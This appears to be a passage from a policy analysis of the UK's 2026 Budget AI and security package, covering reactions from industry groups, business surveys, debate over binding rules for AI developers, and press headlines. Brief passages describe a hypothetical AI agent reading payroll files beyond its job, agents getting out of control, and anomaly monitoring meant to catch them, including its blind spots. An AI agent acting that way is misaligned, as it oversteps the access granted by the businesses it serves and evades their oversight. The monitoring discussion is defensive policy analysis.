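The signatories stand to win many of the contracts, so their estimate should be read with some caution. They also evidently defined sovereignty loosely, as having the infrastructure in Britain and some control over it, whoever owned the supplier. The signatories included executives from BT and Cosine, but also from Telefónica Tech, Leonardo, HPE and Sopra Steria, whose parent companies are Spanish, Italian, American and French respectively.

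The package was the government's practical answer, and it fell far short of the £20 billion requested in the letter. There is a case for spending less, because £20 billion would average £4 billion a year and some of it would go on models that could be out of date before the data centres were finished. But the extra £60 million for a fund is for buying shares in companies, while the letter was mostly about infrastructure, so the fund is not a smaller version of the same proposal.

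UKAI, a trade body for more than 270 AI businesses, complained more about the lack of an overall plan than about the amount of money, though it also wanted substantial funding for a single national strategy. Two days after the Treasury's statement, Koopman (2026) reported in *Tech bosses warn chancellor UK risks surrendering to foreign AI giants* that UKAI had warned Britain could become a "vassal state". UKAI's chief executive, Tim Flagg, welcomed the Sovereign AI Fund, the hardware plan and the government's wider AI action plan, but said that "nothing joins them together".

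Flagg has a point, although the June plan tried to coordinate policy, at least on hardware. A single strategy would force ministers to decide which kinds of dependence they will accept. They might allow American models for drafting letters but insist on a British alternative for running the power grid. The fund, the covenant and the biosecurity lab now each imply a different answer.

UKAI cited a recent Google Cloud outage that had affected banks, businesses and courts as proof of the risk of relying on a few overseas providers. If the fault was in Google's software, a Google data centre in Britain could have failed too. In that case, a second provider might have helped the courts, but building more data centres would not have.

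Ben Spencer, the Conservatives' shadow AI minister, was worried about access to foreign technology rather than dependence on it. He told Sky News that Britain needed "a clear plan to access the world's best technology", and asked how the government's approach fitted with Burnham's wish to align more closely with the European Union. According to Black Country Radio, he wanted ministers to rule out "regulatory alignment that restricts access to vital US technology" for defence and cyber security.

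Companies do sometimes withhold products because of European rules. In 2024 Meta chose not to release a new AI model that could handle images in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Spencer's worry applies less to defence, because the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military or national security purposes. A hospital's cyber defences might not qualify for that exemption, so his question deserves an answer. He also assumes that Britain's defences need American technology, which is the dependence the Treasury said it was cutting.

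## How did business, AI policy groups and the press respond?

Business groups were much warmer about the AI package than about the Budget as a whole. The CBI, the employers' group, backed the government's main argument for the package on the day the package came out, but complained a month later that the Budget had left too many questions open. Technology firms welcomed the money but wanted guidance on using AI. AI safety campaigners had long asked instead for binding rules on the companies that build the most powerful models. News outlets disagreed about what the money was for.

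### The CBI's endorsement

In the Sky News report that Black Country Radio republished, Jordan Cummins, a CBI director, said Healey was "right to put security, resilience and trust at the heart" of Britain's approach to AI. He added that firms would adopt AI "faster and at greater scale" once they were confident that it was safe, secure and working in the interests of their staff.

Cummins's argument is very close to the Treasury's but improves on it. The Treasury had written about the confidence of investors and innovators, whereas Cummins wrote about the firms that would use AI. He also mentioned trust and made the interests of the workforce a condition of adoption.

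But he was careful about how much he endorsed. He made the uncontroversial point that firms will adopt AI when they are confident in it, but did not say that a biosecurity laboratory or a cyber shield would give them that confidence. Most firms in the government's own survey had said that doubts about trust neither stopped nor delayed their adoption of AI.

Sky published its report before the Treasury released its statement at six in the morning, so Cummins had probably heard the outline in advance. Departments often arrange a supportive quote from a business group before an announcement, and reporters also call these groups for quotes. Either way, Cummins commented before the CBI's members could have read the plan. His quote is decent evidence of the CBI's general views on AI and security, but weak evidence of what businesses thought of these programmes.

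The CBI had also welcomed the AI plans of the previous Chancellor, Rachel Reeves. After she gave the Mais lecture, an annual lecture on economic policy, in March, the CBI's policy chief, John Foster, praised her support for AI and quantum technology as part of "advancing the UK's growth mission" (CBI, 2026). When the next Chancellor talked about security, the CBI did too. The summer's incidents with AI agents may have changed minds at the CBI, as they did in government. But a lobby group needs whoever is in office to listen to it, and using the minister's own terms is an easy way to get a hearing.

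The CBI quote, with its condition about the workforce, can't represent both the companies that want AI to cut their costs and the companies that want the state to buy more of it. The CBI has about 850 direct members, including Barclays and BT, and more through over 100 trade associations, according to Young (2026), in *CBI chief calls for action, not "ten more years of promises"*. Barclays was cutting jobs in a drive involving AI, and executives from BT had signed the £20 billion letter.

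### The CBI's verdict on the whole Budget

Before the Budget, the CBI campaigned on the cost of doing business. Its *Autumn Budget analysis 2026* (2026) lists its requests, which included taking old policy costs off business electricity bills, reforming business rates and raising the pay threshold at which employers start to pay National Insurance, a tax on wages.

The last of these bears directly on AI and jobs. When the CBI made the request, employers paid 15% on pay above £5,000 a year. A large company that hired a 23-year-old on £25,000 therefore paid £3,000 in tax, while a company that subscribed to an AI model paid no such tax on the subscription. The CBI said a higher threshold would support entry-level jobs, which Simon Johnson of the AI Economics Institute thinks are most at risk. The tax cut would be expensive, and it would also help employers who were going to hire anyway. But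 it would make trainees cheaper relative to software, which research on jobs does not do.

Rain Newton-Smith, the CBI's chief executive, was more critical in remarks released before her speech to its annual conference on 23 November. She said, "The budget left too many question marks over our economy", and called the "burden of doubt" the biggest challenge facing business. She wanted decisions and detail from the coming spending review.

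None of the remarks Young reported was about the AI package, but the complaint applies to it too, because a company hoping to sell to the new cyber programmes can't plan much around sums without dates.

### What happened to business confidence

The Treasury had promised that the October package would give investors and innovators confidence. In the days after the Budget, business confidence fell sharply.

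The Institute of Directors (IoD), which represents company directors, polled its members before and after Healey's speech. Xinhua's *British business confidence drops following Budget 2026* (2026) gives the results:

| IoD index | September | October, before the Budget | After the Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue expectations | 21 | 28 | 8 |
| Investment intentions | −8 | 1 | −9 |
| Employment expectations | Not reported | 2 | −6 |

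The Treasury had trailed the AI package on 24 October, and before Budget day all three indices (the "before" column) were at their highest for more than a year. A few hundred million pounds for AI is very unlikely to have moved British directors' revenue expectations in either direction. Anna Leach, the IoD's chief economist, attributed the fall to the Budget's effect on the public finances. She said Healey had used up a good deal of his fiscal headroom, so directors would worry that further tax rises were still possible.

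Small firms gave similar answers. *‘Punished in every way’* (Hunt, 2026) reported a survey of hundreds of customers of Capital on Tap, which provides credit cards to small businesses. It found that 52% expected the Budget to leave them worse off, a third expected no real difference and 10% expected to gain. People who answer a credit card company's survey are not a fair sample of British business, and firms that rely on business credit cards may be shorter of cash than most, but about five times as many respondents expected to lose as to gain.

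One in three of these firms named the higher minimum wage as the biggest effect. A higher minimum wage makes software that does part of a job better value, so the measure small employers disliked most may do more for AI adoption than anything in the security package, though it would be the kind of adoption that workers fear. Neither the firms nor ministers dwelt on this possibility.

The British Chambers of Commerce (BCC), which represents local business groups, had warned about costs a week before the Budget. Its president, Andy Haldane, formerly chief economist at the Bank of England, urged Healey to "do no further harm" (Ingham (2026), in *Haldane urges Chancellor to "do no further harm" to business at Budget*). The BCC's figures showed that only 17% of firms planned to invest more. AI tools are cheap to try, so a firm can start using one without an investment plan. But economists expect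 the large gains to come from redesigning the business around AI, which takes substantial spending and management time, and a firm that is holding back investment will probably put that off.

On the Monday before the Budget, Ingham's article on the AI package ran beside the news that Alex Depledge, who had advised Reeves on entrepreneurship, had quit the Treasury and told Healey that founders were "no sideshow". Her resignation may have had nothing to do with AI, but the timing was awkward for the Treasury, which had just promised innovators more confidence.

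### Technology firms: more money, and clearer guidance

UKTN, a news site for the British technology industry, called the response to the Budget "mixed". Callegari's round-up for the site quotes people who run technology companies, each of whom wanted more of something similar to what their company sells.

Nik Kairinos, chief executive of the AI monitoring software company RAIDS AI, called the half a billion pounds for AI safety and security "encouraging" and said the key would be where the money went. He thought companies had adopted AI faster than they had learned to govern it. He wanted clear guidelines, audit trails of AI systems' actions, human oversight of autonomous agents, and continuous monitoring that compares a system's activity with its normal behaviour.

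The last of these works roughly like fraud detection on a bank card. If a company's AI agent normally opens 200 invoices a day and writes to one database, but starts reading payroll files at night, the monitoring software raises an alarm or cuts off its access, even if nobody has written a rule about payroll files. The method needs a period of normal behaviour to learn from, and it produces false alarms when the agent's job changes. It is also worse at catching gradual changes than sudden ones.

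Kairinos would profit if the government required every company to do this, but he may well be right, because Narayan, who did not sell monitoring software, had made the same point about monitoring after the summer's incidents.

Tony Kounnis, who runs the facial recognition company Face Int UK, has a weaker case. He called the lack of any mention of facial recognition in the Budget "a glaring oversight". He said the technology was already helping to tackle crime and protect borders, but also that many people had understandable concerns about how others store and use images of their faces. Those concerns are a good reason for ministers to settle the rules before they spend more on the technology. Kounnis may partly agree, since he asked for bolder plans that would build public trust.

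Ritam Gandhi of Studio Graphene, which builds digital products for other companies, was the most satisfied. He welcomed the support for founders and wanted Britain to keep investing in AI capability and in the conditions that help firms adopt AI.

On Budget day Tarek Nseir, whose company Valliance advises businesses on using AI, told Koopman that businesses needed clearer guidance. This was much the same request as Kairinos made. Confused clients may pay consultants for advice, but not if they are too unsure to start using AI. UKAI, the AI trade body, wanted a single national strategy.

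Neither Kairinos nor Nseir specified what he meant by "guidance". A two-page note from the NCSC on what an AI agent should be allowed to access would help a small firm at almost no cost. A legal standard would help more, because a firm that met it could show a court or an insurer that it had taken reasonable care, but the standard would take years to produce and some firms would resent the paperwork. Kairinos and Nseir were both asking for help for the companies that use AI rather than restrictions on the companies that make it.

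Security firms had been making the same argument as the Treasury for some time. IT Brief UK's *Autumn Budget criticised for vague AI plans & lack of cyber focus* (2025) collected complaints about the previous Budget, delivered in November 2025. In another IT Brief UK round-up, Mike Maddison, chief executive of the security company NCC Group, called that Budget a "missed opportunity" to recognise how cyber security supports economic resilience and long-term growth. He said secure digital change was vital to "competitiveness and public trust".

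The Treasury adopted more or less the same argument eleven months later, including the point about trust. NCC Group is paid to test other companies' defences, so it had an obvious interest. Maddison also gave a better example than ministers did in October, citing a year of attacks that had disrupted services, supply chains and jobs. A cyber attack that shuts a factory for a month directly reduces growth, and this is clear without guessing how confident the factory's owners feel about AI.

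### Can spending replace rules for AI developers?

People who worry about the most powerful AI systems were mainly concerned with what the package left to the goodwill of the companies building them. Labour had promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The package paid for testing and monitoring but placed no legal duty on those companies.

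Policy and campaign groups had pressed for such duties well before the Budget. By the end of 2025 ControlAI, a campaign group, had won the support of more than 100 British parliamentarians for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In a 2025 survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Both the campaign and the survey concerned regulation in general and came before Healey's package, so neither was a response to it. But the survey suggests that legislation might do as much as funding a laboratory to increase public trust in AI.

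The government had been publicly cautious about legislation all year. In January, when Starmer was still prime minister, Kendall described "a pragmatic approach on regulation" and said "we don't stymie business with unnecessary red tape". She then praised the AI Security Institute as a "huge advantage", which suggests a strategy of prioritising expertise and imposing as few obligations as possible. Under Burnham, Narayan moved slightly towards rules with the possible changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but his blunt demand that developers not release systems they cannot control was only an appeal to the companies.

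The trouble with relying on goodwill is that a company can support one public body and still choose which of its models another one sees. In September, Business Matters ran the headline "Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute", which appears in the news list beside *IoD urges Healey to unlock private investment in Autumn Budget* (Young, 2026). There can be ordinary reasons for not submitting a model, such as its similarity to one the institute has already tested. A month later, Anthropic promised up to £100 million in support for the AI Biosecurity Lab.

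More money for the institute does not change this. The £120 million can pay for better tests, which may make companies keener to take part because they learn about flaws before their customers do. But HM Treasury went further and wrote that the institute would develop technical standards "to ensure risks are mitigated", which the standards can't do while companies are free to ignore them.

Competition also makes voluntary testing unreliable. Suppose two companies are about to release rival models, and proper testing takes three weeks. If only one waits for the institute, it loses three weeks of sales and press coverage to the other. Both might prefer everyone to wait, but neither can make that happen alone. A legal duty to test before release would remove this disadvantage, at least for companies that want to sell in Britain.

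There are serious arguments against requiring testing by law now. If the law took effect before the state had enough skilled testers, it would cause either long delays or approvals without proper scrutiny, so it makes sense to build up the institute first. Britain is also a fairly small market. If it demanded more than larger countries do, companies could release their models elsewhere and leave British users waiting, which is close to what Ben Spencer feared from EU rules. And a British law could do little to slow AI development in general. Sky reported that critics want it slowed down, but that leaders in the United States and China, where most AI companies are based, have shown little interest in doing so.

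These are good reasons to spend money before passing a law and to keep the law narrow, but not to go without a law. For example, a duty to tell the National Agentic Security Unit when an agent gets out of control would not delay any release.

Koopman reported that the government had promised in the Budget to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. This was the closest the Budget came to a binding rule. Liability applies after the event, which suits common, moderate losses like a leaked customer list. It is less suited to catastrophes, the main concern of the people who worry most about AI, because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth.

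### Which parts of the package made the headlines?

The Treasury, Sky News, City AM, Business Matters and The Next Web all described the same list of spending, apart from the two items added on Budget day. The table shows which purpose came first in each headline and how much of the package went to it. For the Treasury, it uses the summary line beneath the headline. The shares are based on the fixed sums published at the time, which totalled £621 million before the Budget and £685 million afterwards.

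| Outlet and date | Put first | Sum in the headline | Money for that purpose | Share of package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HM Treasury, 24 October | Opportunities "in every postcode" | None | £48m | 8% |
| City AM (Koopman), 24 October | Not leaving workers behind | £600m | £23m, plus £10m a year | 4% to 8% |
| Sky News (Black Country Radio), 24 October | Defence against threats | £600m | £415m | 67% |
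| Business Matters (Ingham), 26 October | The biosecurity lab | £100m | £100m | 16% |
| The Next Web (Stan), 26 October | Cyber defence | £130m | £130m | 21% |
| City AM (Koopman), 28 October | Boosting British tech firms | £700m | £145m | 21% |

Some of these figures depend on what one counts. For "every postcode", the table includes the chip design academy in Edinburgh and the local AI partnerships. HM Treasury illustrated the phrase with Edinburgh and with the Manchester cyber centre, which has no published sum. Two cities are weak support for a claim about every postcode. The partnerships with mayors support it better, since the Treasury said, according to Ingham, that they would support local businesses and give workers AI skills. The phrase was not written for AI, but comes from "Good growth in every postcode", the title of a chapter in HM Treasury's Budget document.

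The Treasury's summary first promised opportunities in every postcode, then bigger British AI firms, then protection from threats. The amounts ran the other way, with £48 million for places, £120 million for the fund and procurement scheme for British firms, and £415 million for security. The Treasury did not hide the security items, which it listed first further down the page. It evidently thought local growth made a better opening than bioweapons, and for most readers it was probably right.

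Sky, by contrast, reported in its headline that the UK was spending £600 million "to defend against AI health and security threats", and its report mentioned fears that AI could wipe out humanity. The items listed at the end of the report, together with the biosecurity and AI Security Institute money mentioned earlier in it, come to £621 million. Of that, £206 million goes to things like robotics companies, chip designers and a prize for healthcare ideas. That leaves £415 million for defence, so the headline overstated it by almost half.

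It also blurred where the threats come from. Sky wrote of threats "from artificial intelligence", but the biosecurity programme is meant to use AI to catch dangerous pathogens whatever their origin, including flu viruses that jump from poultry to people. Without the £165 million for biosecurity, the security share falls to 40%. Even if every cyber attack counts as a threat from AI, the true share for such threats must be between 40% and 67%, because some of the lab's work will concern pathogens that AI helped to design.

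City AM was less accurate in its Budget-day headline, which described Healey as betting £700 million on AI "to boost British tech firms". The fund, the procurement scheme and the challenge fund for British AI and cyber companies total £145 million. British firms may also win contracts from the other programmes, so the real benefit could be larger, but it would have to be nearly five times that amount to justify the headline. The article itself was more accurate. Its first sentence said the money would go to AI safety as well as tech firms, and most of the items it listed were for security. The headline probably left out safety and security because City AM's readers work in finance and business.

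The paper's earlier headline, about workers, paired Healey's vow with the £600 million total, so a hurried reader could easily have thought the money was for workers. In the article, Koopman made clear that the largest share was for security and that the new money for studying jobs was £10 million a year.

The Next Web and Business Matters avoided the problem by naming a part of the package and giving the right sum for it. The Next Web also put the "£600m+" total in its headline, so readers could see how much of it was for cyber defence. It linked the money to the PHP flaws and quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, who said "we need to padlock our systems". EconoTimes reported the security total best, putting £415 million in its headline, though few British voters will have seen it.

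City AM's headline on the Saturday used Healey's promise to workers. No other phrase from ministers, including "every postcode", appeared in these headlines.
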